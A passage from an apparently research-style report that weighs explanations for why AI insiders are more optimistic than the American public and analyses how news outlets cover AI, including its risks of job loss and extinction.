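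Participants often brought up competition. In 12 of the interviews, they expected companies to hold back their best research systems to avoid helping rivals, though in ten they expected the need for money to push companies to release them. A startup founder said that the companies "need to and want to win against each other" and must keep raising billions from investors. On this view, a researcher who thinks her company is moving too fast may still see no way for it to slow down alone.

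A similar resignation appears in an older and broader set of interviews. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, held 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals, some in 2021 and some in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. They recruited participants through LinkedIn events about AI. The participants ranged from data scientists and managers to a lawyer and a salesperson, and half lived in the United States.

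Many participants thought companies would inevitably keep building bigger systems. On whether that was good or bad, one said, "It's not for me to judge." Participants also tended to place responsibility for AI's harms elsewhere, most often on the data, and left difficult trade-offs to other people and institutions. One denied that there was any trade-off between ethics and profit, because nobody would buy an untrustworthy product. One exception was a participant who said that when a government offered his company a project to automate a university's scholarship decisions, he blocked it and tried to convince the government that it was a bad idea.

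When these professionals discussed right and wrong, they usually stressed only AI's benefits or only its risks. Some of the optimists hoped AI would rescue people from their own failings, and one thought it could pull humanity out of a "downward spiral". In surveys, by contrast, mixed feelings are very common among both scientists and tech workers. Perhaps people report both views in a survey but argue for one side in conversation. Anthis and colleagues also found that senior people were more anxious about keeping up with the field, while younger ones were more excited by the pace of change.

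*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses also often described AI development as inevitable. A vice-president of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that the "genie is already out of the bottle". This belief is useful to companies that want to avoid new rules, but the interviews suggest that many people in the field also hold it privately.

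### Employees who sign letters

Some insiders have criticised their employers openly. In June 2024, 11 current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI could bring unprecedented benefits but also carried serious risks, from deeper inequality to human extinction. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who go public when other channels fail. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was important.

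Six of the signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. If current staff are afraid to sign, there is more disagreement than can be seen in public.

In November 2025, Amazon employees published a letter with a wider range of complaints and more than 1,000 signatures, all anonymous. They warned that the company's rush into AI would damage democracy, jobs and the climate. They wanted Amazon to run its data centres on clean energy, give ordinary employees a say in how it uses AI, and refuse to supply AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation. Amazon responded by defending its climate record.

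The letter shows that some Amazon employees fear for jobs much as the public does. Unlike most newspaper readers, they could watch their own employer introduce AI while it was cutting staff. We can't tell from the letter what the typical employee thinks, because its thousand signatories are well under 1% of Amazon's workforce and a campaign group of employees organised it.

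## Tests of why insiders are more optimistic

Insiders could be more optimistic than the public for several reasons. Most of the AI experts Pew surveyed were men, and most kinds of insiders are better educated than the public. People who believe in AI may also choose to work on it. Once they work in the industry, they may make money from AI, understand it better, use it more, or have more faith in the companies that sell it. Insiders and the public may also react differently to news, but only experiments can test that properly.

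A trait can help to explain the gap only if insiders are more likely than the public to have it, and if people who have it are more optimistic than people who don't. Multiplying the two differences gives a rough size:

points explained = (share of insiders with the trait − share of the public with it) × (share of optimists among people with it − share among people without it)

Suppose 90% of insiders and 40% of the public drink coffee, and 30% of coffee drinkers are optimistic about AI, compared with 20% of everyone else. The formula multiplies the 50-point difference in coffee drinking by the 10-point difference in optimism, so coffee would account for five points of the optimism gap between insiders and the public. But this assumes that coffee causes optimism. More likely, office workers drink more coffee and also have more use for AI. The results are therefore usually best treated as upper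 limits on how much a factor explains.

### Sex, education and income

Sex is the easiest trait to test, because McClain and colleagues give separate figures for men and women. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country, and the overall figure was 56%. If *m* is the share of men, then

63*m* + 36(1 − *m*) = 56

which makes *m* about 74%. With equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would have been 49.5%. The public is already close to half and half, so its 17% stays the same and the gap falls from 39 points to 32.5. On this calculation, the surplus of men accounts for 6.5 points, or about a sixth of the gap.

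This assumes that the men and women who answered are typical of those in the field, which Pew could not check. The 74% is also inferred from rounded figures. Pew counted 21% women, fewer than the 26% implied here, and some respondents may have given another answer or none.

A bigger assumption is that sex itself explains the difference between men and women. The conferences Pew drew on ranged from research and business to ethics and identity. If a larger share of the women than of the men spoke at conferences about AI's harms, and people at those conferences are more pessimistic regardless of sex, then conference topic explains some of the difference.

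How much of the gap the sex mix explains also depends on which group one adjusts. Sex matters less among the public, where 22% of men and 12% of women were positive, than among experts. If the public were 74% men, its figure would rise only from 17% to 19.4%, narrowing the gap by 2.4 points. The sex mix therefore explains between 6% and 17% of the gap. Male experts are still 41 points more positive than men in the public, and female experts are 24 points more positive than women in the public.

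The results are similar for Pew's other questions. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. With equal numbers of men and women, that 36-point gap would shrink by 5.5 points, and the 52-point gap on whether AI will benefit people personally would shrink by 3.5 points.

Age differences probably reduce the gap in optimism between insiders and the public. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two probability-sample surveys of about 1,300 American adults each. In the second, from June and July 2026, only 11% of people under 30 expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 21% of people aged 65 and over. Since 40% of Pew's experts were students, they were probably younger than the public on average, so comparing people of the same age might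 widen the gap.

The evidence on education and income is thinner. For the *Carnegie California AI Survey*, Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues (2025) questioned 1,601 Californians from the polling company YouGov's panel. Overall, 27% thought AI was very important to the country's economic growth and competitiveness, compared with 35% of both graduates and people earning over $100,000.

However, people can think AI is important without thinking it is good. When Klaus and colleagues asked whether AI would make California's economy better or worse within three years, 27% said better, and no demographic group reached half. Among Pew's experts, 69% expected a positive effect on the national economy, but over 20 years, which leaves more time for benefits to arrive. Even so, a degree and a good salary seem unlikely to be enough to make most people optimistic.

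In the same survey, though, people earning under $50,000 and renters were more likely than others to think AI would reduce their own job opportunities. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports a HarrisX poll of workers earning under the same amount, in which 48% saw potential in AI and 52% were fearful or unsure about what it might do to their jobs. But HarrisX surveyed only lower-paid workers, so its poll can't show whether better-paid workers feel differently.

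Financially comfortable people may also be more optimistic in general. DHM Research's *CA Pulse* (2026), a poll of 500 Californian adults, found that 55% rated the state's economy as poor and 56% thought it was getting worse. People who are pessimistic about the economy may expect little good from any new technology. An engineer with a rising salary has less reason to be pessimistic, and her general optimism would show up in a poll about AI as optimism about AI.

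### People who believed in AI before they joined

Selection means that optimists go into AI and pessimists stay away or leave. If selection explains the gap, insiders should have been optimistic before they started working in AI, and their years in the job should have changed their views little.

The best evidence that the technology industry attracts people with distinctive values predates ChatGPT. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019), David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of technology companies and compared them with political donors and the public. The entrepreneurs favoured globalisation and redistribution, including higher taxes on the wealthy, and were liberal on social issues, but they were conservative about regulating business. This combination was rare among other rich people.

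Self-interest alone doesn't explain technology entrepreneurs' views well, because entrepreneurs who cared only about their own money would oppose higher taxes as well as regulation. Broockman and colleagues attribute these views partly to values the entrepreneurs already held. They also surveyed computer science and biology students at Stanford and found some of the same differences between the two groups, before either had built a career.

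The study didn't ask what AI would do to society, and its entrepreneurs may not represent AI researchers. Most of Pew's experts worried that government would regulate AI too little, which suggests that they didn't share the entrepreneurs' dislike of regulation. The study does support the general idea that people in technology can share opinions that didn't come from their jobs.

Pew's figures for men and women offer another possible test, but the result depends on whether one compares differences or ratios. Women are a minority in AI, so those who enter the field might need to be unusually keen on it. If so, the gap between female experts and other women should be especially wide. It is 24 percentage points, narrower than the 41-point gap between male experts and other men. However, both male and female experts were about three times as likely to be positive as the public of the same sex,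 so the gaps are similar when measured as ratios.

Selection is also clearly incomplete. About half of the practitioners in Loakman and Lin's study still worked in the field despite thinking AI was harming society. Some of the company researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were sure that AI would transform the world and were alarmed by that. The field may select more for people who think AI is important than for people who think it is good.

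### A financial stake

If money makes insiders optimistic, the people with the most to gain should be the most optimistic. Founders fit this prediction, but they also have more control over their work than other tech workers, and people who expect to fail don't usually start companies.

Pew's comparison of experts at universities and private companies seems a more direct test. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private companies, a difference too large to be chance.

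Company staff may be more optimistic than professors because people think well of an industry that pays them. The 21-point gap could also arise without pay affecting anyone's judgement, because people who distrust AI companies would be less likely to apply for jobs there and more likely to quit. Staff may also know things that professors don't. If they have watched colleagues delay a product for months to fix a safety problem, their greater confidence could be justified.

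Following the same people through their careers could help distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a professor joins an AI company, leaves after five years and sells her shares. If self-interest shapes her opinion, her confidence in companies should rise when she joins and fall after she sells. If the difference comes from selection, meaning that people who join are already more confident, her confidence should be high before she joins and change little afterwards. If she learned something reassuring at the company, her confidence should rise after she joins and stay high after she leaves. Pew surveyed each expert only once, so its figures are consistent with all three explanations.

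Company salaries can't explain the whole gap in optimism between experts and the public. About 66% of Pew's experts worked at colleges or universities, and 56% of all the experts expected AI to be good for the country. Even if every expert who worked elsewhere had expected this, a third of the university experts would have had to agree to reach 56%. The true share of university experts must be higher, since the other experts were surely not unanimous. University experts were therefore at least twice as likely as the public to be positive.

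Academics have financial interests too. Some consult for companies, many compete for grants that are easier to win when AI is in fashion, and students may hope for an industry job. But LEAP's superforecasters are optimistic, which suggests that people don't need a stake in AI to expect good from it.

### Knowledge

If the deficit model that many AI researchers hold is right, people who know more about AI should be more favourable to it.

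In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it. They drew on data from several countries and six further studies. Most people they had asked to predict the result got it wrong.

Tully and colleagues explain that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it because it seems magical to them. A person who doesn't know how a language model works may feel awe when it writes a poem, while someone who knows that it predicts one word after another is less impressed. The effect was strongest for tasks that seem to require human qualities, such as giving emotional support. For tasks that don't, such as analysing test results, people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it.

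But this isn't quite the opposite of what the AI researchers believe, because the people who knew less were keener to use AI even though they tended to see it as less capable and less ethical, and were somewhat more afraid of it. Pew's question about the country is about people's overall judgement of AI, so knowledge could still make people judge AI more favourably while making them less eager to use it. The study also compared ordinary people with one another, and few of them would have known as much as someone who trains models for a living.

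Knowledge might also make people more optimistic by helping those with no view form one, but the public's uncertainty doesn't explain why so few people expect AI to do good. Leaving out everyone who told Pew they weren't sure how AI would affect the country raises the positive share only to 20% among the public and 60% among the experts, and the gap is still about 39 points. The public's uncertainty does affect how many people expect harm.

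People who hear a lot about AI aren't always more positive about it. In the Annenberg survey from June and July, 89% of people under 30 had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 69% of people aged 65 and over. Yet 47% of the younger group expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30% of the older group. People can hear a lot about AI without understanding it, though, and young people have more of their careers at stake.

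Americans' self-rated knowledge of AI barely changed while their opinion of it worsened. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 45% thought they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI in March 2026, compared with 47% in April 2025. This small fall could easily be due to chance, so a loss of knowledge is unlikely to have caused the change in opinion.

### Daily use

Chatbot use is a more promising explanation, because nearly all of the experts Pew surveyed had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. If using chatbots makes people optimistic, frequent users among the public should view AI much as insiders do.

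The Annenberg surveys group people by how often they used AI in the past month. Light users used it between once and "a few times", and heavy users used it "many times" or almost every day. In June and July 2026, about a third of adults were heavy users and a fifth were non-users. The table shows what each group expected over the next ten years. The row on medical research comes from the February and March survey.

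| What respondents expected | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive effect on the country | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Negative effect on the country | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Positive effect on medical research | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| Positive effect on education and skills | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| Positive effect on employment and jobs | 7% | 10% | 16% |
| Negative effect on employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
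| Negative effect on privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were three times as likely as non-users to expect AI to be good for the country. Like Pew's experts, they were much more hopeful than other people about medicine and education, but just as worried about some of the harms.

Jobs are the exception. Experts were much less worried than the public about job losses in general, but heavy users were as likely as non-users to expect AI to be bad for employment. In the earlier survey, heavy users were also about as worried as other people about losing their own jobs or hours. Excluding people who weren't working, about 46% of non-users, 39% of light users and 42% of heavy users were worried. So if the public used AI more, its gap with experts might narrow on medicine but probably not on jobs.

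If everyone in the June–July survey had been as positive as the heavy users, the share of positive answers would have been 29% instead of 18%. That 11-point difference is more than a quarter of the 39-point gap Pew found between experts and the public. The comparison is rough because Pew's surveys date from 2024 and asked about the next 20 years, although Pew's surveys and the June–July survey all offered a middle answer and "not sure". The heavy users were still far less positive than Pew's experts (29% against 56%).

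It isn't clear how much of the 11 points is due to using AI. People who like AI are more likely to use it, and people who are afraid of it may refuse to. Differences between age groups also suggest that other things matter more than use. Heavy use was most common among people aged 30 to 49 (46%) and least common among those aged 65 and over (21%), yet 21% of each group were positive about AI's effect on the country. Among people under 30, 37% were heavy users and only 11% were positive.

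Changes over time don't support a strong effect of use either. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened. In the Annenberg surveys, the share who used AI almost every day fell from 22% in the spring to 16% in the summer, but the share who expected it to be good for the country stayed about the same (17% and 18%). Something else could have cancelled out the effect of use in both cases. A better test would check whether people who started using AI more became more positive. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, so its data could be used for this test, but its report gives only the overall changes.

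In the April 2026 California poll, covered in DHM Research's *Californians Are Using AI at Work, But Still Doubt Its Payoff*, 54% of employed people used AI at work at least sometimes. Among all respondents, 55% thought the AI industry was having a negative effect on the availability of good jobs, and 55% thought the same about income inequality. Workers who used AI were only modestly more optimistic, and on balance they too saw more harm than benefit on both issues.

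On a different question, the difference was large. DHM Research found that 62% of workers who used AI thought it was good for workers, compared with 27% of those who didn't. Yet 45% of the users thought it could replace their own job, eight points more than among all employed people. The poll included 500 adults, so the groups of users and non-users must be small, and these figures could easily be off by several points. But the 35-point difference is too large to dismiss. People can apparently find AI useful at work and still expect it to damage the labour market.

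Just Capital (2026) found in August that daily AI users were the strongest supporters of a pause in AI development. But 40% of them also thought a broader economic downturn would be a major problem if development paused, compared with 26% of the whole sample. Both results are possibly because people who use AI every day expect it to have larger effects of every kind. This would match LEAP's experts, who forecast more change than the public does.

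### Trust in the companies

People who distrust AI companies have a reason to expect harm. A participant in TechEquity's *2025 California AI Compass* (2025) complained that "companies are ramming things through fast, and it feels sketchy." If trust explains why insiders are more optimistic, they should trust AI companies much more than the public does.

Pew's experts were almost as likely as the public to have little or no confidence in companies (55% and 59%). Even if trusting companies turned every pessimist into an optimist, this four-point difference could explain at most four points of the gap in optimism. University experts were about as distrustful as the public (60% and 59%) but at least twice as likely to expect AI to be good for the country.

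Distrust could still affect the public more than it affects experts. An expert who distrusts a company may think she can avoid its products or spot their mistakes, while someone with less control may feel powerless. Pew's published figures can't show whether distrust has this effect, because they don't compare how hopeful people are when they trust companies and when they don't.

Distrust of technology companies also depends on what people are asked to trust them with. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 47% of American adults trusted technology companies at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, and 46% trusted them not much or not at all. For health care providers, 74% had at least some trust. But 59% of Californians surveyed by Klaus and colleagues said they didn't trust companies to build and use AI in ways that protect their personal data.

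### Living near the industry

The San Francisco Bay Area allows a different kind of test, because most of its residents don't work in AI but many have neighbours who do, and the region's economy depends on the industry. If contact with AI and its makers produces optimism, Bay Area residents should be more optimistic about AI than people elsewhere.

Klaus and colleagues found that 55% of employed people in the Bay Area used AI at work daily or occasionally, compared with 44% statewide. They also found that 35% of Bay Area residents thought AI was very important to national growth, compared with 27% of all Californians. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Bay Area Stands Alone on AI* (2025), a commentary on the same survey, Bay Area residents were also less likely than other Californians to think that AI would lead to fewer jobs.

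But the Carnegie Endowment also reports that Bay Area residents worried more than other Californians about bias, harmful content, AI systems making things up and a decline in the quality of work. They were about as worried as other Californians about privacy, fraud and misinformation. Similarly, Pew found that experts worried much less than the public about jobs but as much about bias and false information. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that using AI more has made Bay Area residents more aware of its risks.

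The Bay Area has about a fifth of California's population, so probably only about 300 of the respondents lived there, and small differences could be due to chance. YouGov's panel is also an opt-in sample. Bay Area residents are richer and better educated than most Californians, and some of them moved there because they liked technology, so comparing them with other Californians doesn't separate the effect of contact with the industry from the other explanations.

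Living near technology companies hasn't made people trust them. Joint Venture Silicon Valley (2026), a regional think tank, found in its latest Silicon Valley Poll that more than three in four residents thought leading tech companies had too much power. The Star's *Silicon Valley is too powerful, has lost its moral compass, majority say* (2024) reports that 75% of registered voters thought the same in the 2024 poll, and 69% thought Silicon Valley had lost its moral compass.

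The national figure is similar. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans held that view in a survey. The Little Tech Association, which commissioned the survey, represents smaller technology companies and has an interest in that answer.

Much of the Bay Area's discontent is about money. *Joint Venture survey shows optimism has 'fizzled' in Silicon Valley* (Bensen, 2026) reports that 53% of the 1,801 people surveyed thought hard work alone was not enough to get ahead and build a good life in the area. Joint Venture Silicon Valley also reports that almost half struggled to cover their monthly expenses. The industry's success can make life worse for neighbours who don't share in it, because well-paid workers push up housing prices.

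Joint Venture's chief executive, Russell Hancock, concluded from the poll that "tech is split" on AI and that half are deeply fearful, he told the *San Jose Mercury News*. This fits the mixed feelings that Segal and Rachitsky found among tech workers. It also fits Loakman and Lin's finding of no significant difference between respondents who worked in technology outside AI and the rest of the public.

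### Which explanations have the best evidence

The ratio of men to women is the best-supported explanation, because Pew measured both the difference between the groups and the difference in optimism on the same question. It is also one of the smaller explanations, accounting for at most 6.5 points of the gap.

Another possible explanation is daily use of AI. In a national probability sample, heavy users are clearly more optimistic. Use could account for up to 11 points of the gap between insiders and the public, but some of that must come from optimists choosing to use AI. Daily use also doesn't explain why experts worry less about jobs.

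There is less direct evidence for selection, meaning that people already optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field, than for the idea that using AI makes people optimistic, but selection may explain more of the gap. It is consistent with the entrepreneurs' values and with what insiders say about who joins AI companies, and it could produce a large gap even among academics who own no shares in any company. The evidence lacks a survey that asks people about AI before they enter the field and again several years later.

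A financial stake probably helps explain the optimism of founders, executives and investors, though little evidence separates its effect from that of selection. It is a less convincing explanation for Pew's experts, who are mostly academics. Education and income are harder to rank as explanations because the only figures come from one state and are mostly about AI's importance to the economy.

The case that knowledge explains the gap in optimism is weaker still, because the evidence conflicts and the public's uncertainty hardly affects the gap. Trust in companies is the weakest explanation. It may account for why some members of the public are more pessimistic than others, but the experts Pew surveyed trust companies too little for this to explain why they are so much more optimistic than the public.

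Together, differences in sex and AI use account for at most 17.5 points of the 39-point gap. The true total is probably smaller, because men are more likely than women to expect to use AI at work, so the two explanations overlap. More than half of the gap has no measured cause.

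## What the news says about AI

Critics of the press often call its coverage of AI alarmist. They may mean that most stories are negative, or that too many are about frightening outcomes such as mass unemployment and human extinction. Researchers can check both by content analysis, in which people or software classify many news items by topic, tone or message. Some critics also mean that the news makes these outcomes look more likely than they are, which is much harder to check because nobody knows how likely they are.

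### Before ChatGPT

The longest record of AI news coverage comes from one newspaper, the *New York Times*. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million of its articles from 1986 to 2016 and pulled out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic and marked any specific hopes or fears in it.

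Optimistic articles were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones throughout the thirty years. But the newspaper published far more about AI after 2009, so its readers saw many more stories of both kinds. The share of AI articles that mentioned humans losing control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s, and the share that mentioned worries about jobs rose sharply towards the end. The numbers are small, with only 231 mentions of loss of control in the whole period. They are probably also a little too high, because Fast and Horvitz counted a fear if just one of the three workers saw it.

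Some of these early warnings came from insiders. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz, who works at Microsoft, had co-chaired the panel behind that debate.

In Britain, researchers criticised AI coverage for being promotional rather than alarmist. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen examined eight months of coverage in six mainstream outlets and concluded that it often amplified companies' self-interested claims. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many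 as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government.

Coverage of AI can be both industry-led, meaning that people in the industry supply the story, and alarmist in its message. An example is a report of a chief executive's prediction that AI will cause a disaster.

### The tone of coverage since ChatGPT

Most large studies of news about AI since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 have found more positive coverage than negative. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* covers 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after the launch, and finds a general trend towards cautious optimism. In Australia, Medianet's *AI, work and the media* (2025) rated 71% of media coverage between January and August 2025 as positive. Posts on social media were mostly negative, so people who remember seeing a lot of gloomy items about AI may be thinking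 partly of those posts rather than of journalism.

The most recent figures show more negative coverage. *Hype, hope or harm?*, by CARMA, a company that monitors the media for corporate clients, analysed 12,000 articles from 500 leading outlets in 2025. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) repeated the analysis with 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026. Positive coverage fell from 57% to 47% of the total, and negative coverage rose from 13% to 28%. Some of this may be due to a change in the sample, which covered 45 countries and territories, up from 37. Mentions of AI's opportunities still outnumbered mentions of its risks by two to one, and Sanchis describes the coverage of risks as generally moderate, not alarmist.

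Most of the evidence on the gap between insiders and the public is American, and worldwide averages are a poor guide to what Americans read. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines three prominent US daily newspapers and finds that their tone was cautious, with more attention to everyday uses and present effects than to speculation about the future. Stories were more positive when only developers or vendors spoke about their own tools.

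News coverage could unsettle readers in ways that rating it as positive or negative doesn't capture. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of the *New York Times*, a Dutch newspaper and a Brazilian one between 2020 and 2023. They found that all three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and presented its arrival as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. Magalhães argues that this framing has served the interests of the big technology companies, whose representatives have told the US Senate much the same thing. The framing could also make readers feel powerless, even in a positive story. Pew's Eileen Yam gave lack of control as one of the main reasons for the public's unease.

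People in the technology industry may see a different mix of stories than the general public does. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) covers 22,230 articles from the technology press between 2006 and 2024 and finds them generally positive, though more polarised since 2022. People who work on AI presumably read more of this coverage than other people do. If so, that would meet one of the conditions for news to widen the gap in views, but a count of articles can't show who reads them.

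The evidence that coverage is alarmist comes mainly from headlines. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!* (Samuel, Khanna and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 70,000 headlines and argues that alarmist ones spread fear of AI. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a study of British coverage in early 2023, in which only 13% of headlines were about positive uses of AI. The other 87% weren't all frightening, since a headline can be neutral, and early 2023 was an unusual time. Headlines still matter because many people read nothing else, and most of the studies that found a positive tone coded whole articles.

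### How often stories mention job loss and extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counted the specific risks reported in 42,853 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o identified 16,312 articles (38%) that reported at least one harm or risk, and assigned each to one or more categories of harm.

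| Type of harm or risk | Share of articles reporting harm | Share of all AI articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Societal | 50.6% | 19% |
| Economic, including job loss (part of societal) | 25.3% | 10% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and bias | 32.9% | 13% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and loss of creativity | 14.2% | 5% |
| Unsafe content, such as child abuse images | 8.3% | 3% |
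| Existential | 7.2% | 3% |
| Environmental | 1.9% | 1% |

The last column multiplies the published share by 38%. By this calculation, about one AI article in ten mentioned an economic harm and one in 36 mentioned an existential risk. The share for job loss alone must be lower than one in ten, because the economic category also includes unstable financial markets. The existential category is broad too, and includes AI systems that work against human interests or cause a war.

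These shares are approximate. In a test on 1,060 harms, GPT-4o put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. Some of the 42,853 articles mention AI only in passing, so a study restricted to stories mainly about AI might find more talk of extinction. Most paywalled articles are missing.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of their articles on harms, compared with 6.8%). Allaham and colleagues noticed a similar difference among American outlets in their six-country study. On AI safety, right-leaning outlets concentrated on dangerous abilities that could kill or disempower people, while left-leaning outlets wrote about AI's failings, such as safeguards that are easy to break.

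Job loss has been prominent more recently, but it doesn't dominate. Sanchis found that it made up 13% of the objections to AI in the news in the first half of 2026, behind general ethical concerns at 32%. Among more specific reasons for distrust, job loss came first at 20%, just ahead of misinformation (19%) and cybercrime (18%).

The public's worries about AI follow a different order from the news coverage. In the 27-country study, economic harms were more than three times as common in news articles as existential ones, but when Pew asked Americans an open question about AI's risks, they mentioned loss of control about twice as often as jobs. The comparison is loose because the articles come from many countries and the categories don't match exactly.

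One explanation is that people read some kinds of articles more than others. Freethink reports that a *Guardian* journalist said his piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as his piece on best-case ones. Suppose every article about extinction had five times as many readers as other articles about AI. If one AI article in 36 were about extinction, extinction would then make up about one in eight of the AI articles people read. The real ratio is unknown, and two articles are too few to estimate it, but counts of published articles could easily understate how much alarming news reaches people.

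### Is the North American press harder on AI than on other things?

A high share of negative stories about AI in American newspapers could reflect how they treat AI or a negative tone across all their coverage. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, tried to separate these two explanations. They started with 48,201 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. All the articles contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence", but some were about Air India and many mentioned artificial intelligence only in passing.

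Piper and Pearman used GPT-4o to list the three main topics of each article and kept the 8,924 articles that had AI as one of them. They also randomly selected 1,000 rejected articles from each region, 4,000 in total, for comparison.

GPT-4o and Google's Gemini then wrote a one-sentence moral for every article. They reduced each moral to at most three keywords and labelled the tone as positive, neutral or negative. The table shows the share of negative articles.

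| Region | Articles about AI | Comparison articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| The other three regions | 12.8% to 14.7% | 14.9% to 24.5% |

North American stories about AI were more than twice as likely to be negative as those from elsewhere. Piper and Pearman note that an earlier comparison of 12 countries by Muhammad Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) also found North American coverage relatively negative. But North American stories about other subjects were negative even more often, so on these figures American and Canadian newspapers did not cover AI more negatively than other subjects.

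North American stories about AI weren't especially positive either. The paper's statistical model implies that about 25% of them were positive and 42% neutral, versus 29% and 31% of the comparison articles. The AI stories were less often negative because more of them were neutral. In the other three regions, more than half of the AI stories were positive.

Piper and Pearman also looked at the stories' lessons. They called a story cautionary if at least one of its keywords was on a list of 13, including "risk", "privacy" and "responsibility". Cautionary stories were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than elsewhere. The difference shrank to 5.0 points once they accounted for tone.

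Accounting for tone means comparing only stories of the same tone, whether negative, neutral or positive. For example, two newspapers might both attach a warning to 80% of their negative stories and 40% of the rest. If half of the first paper's stories are negative and none of the second's are, the first will carry warnings in 60% of its stories and the second in 40%. Comparing stories of the same tone removes that 20-point difference. In the real data, it removed about two-thirds of the difference.

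Piper and Pearman conclude that North American caution about AI is part of a broader habit of negative reporting. The remaining 5.0 points don't depend on any one newspaper, because the figure stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 when they left out each newspaper in turn. But the measure of tone has a problem. According to the instructions printed in the paper, the models judged whether a story represents *AI* positively, negatively or neutrally, not whether the story as a whole is gloomy.

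If the models answered the question as written, "tone" is partly a measure of concern about AI. A story that portrays AI badly will usually teach caution, so accounting for tone would remove much of what the study is meant to explain. The 40.8% is hard to interpret for the same reason. It may show how newspapers portray AI when they mention it in passing, rather than how negative they are about everything else. The comparison articles also come from a search for AI, so they aren't a sample of ordinary news.

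The choice of newspapers also affects the comparison between regions. The Chinese state controls *China Daily*, the *South China Morning Post* belongs to Alibaba, which develops AI, and Qatar's government funds Al Jazeera. Some of the difference may arise because outlets outside North America are reluctant to criticise AI, not because North American papers are unusually pessimistic. The North American sample is three elite American newspapers and one Canadian one, with no television or local news.

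Even taken at face value, these results are poor evidence of alarmism. The keywords most typical of North American stories included "skepticism", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias". The last three are criticisms of how people or companies behave, and "skepticism" suggests doubt about AI's abilities rather than panic about them.

### From warning to headline

Although alarming stories are a minority, some of the most prominent ones began with the people who run AI companies.

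On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected researchers.

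The *New York Times* reported in its headline that industry leaders warned of a "risk of extinction" from AI. The headline was accurate but changed the emphasis. The statement was about what governments and others should do, and it gave no estimate of how likely extinction was. Many of the signatories were academics, but the industry leaders were more newsworthy because it is strange for people to warn that their own product might kill everyone. The next month, as Freethink recalls, *Time* put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover.

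The second case began with an interview in May 2025, when Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He said companies like his had a duty to be honest about what was coming. He also described a future in which cancer is cured and the economy grows by 10% a year, while a fifth of people have no work.

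Axios called its article "A white-collar bloodbath". Other outlets repeated the forecast that half of these jobs could disappear, and Amodei discussed it on CNN the same week. His mention of a cure for cancer got much less attention. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said soon afterwards that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei had said on the subject, so even this story was partly a disagreement between two industry insiders.

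In both cases, insiders made the frightening claim and journalists decided how to present it. The journalists' choices made a bigger difference in the second case, where the headline was more dramatic than the forecast and left out its hopeful half. Experiments can test whether headlines like these change readers' minds.

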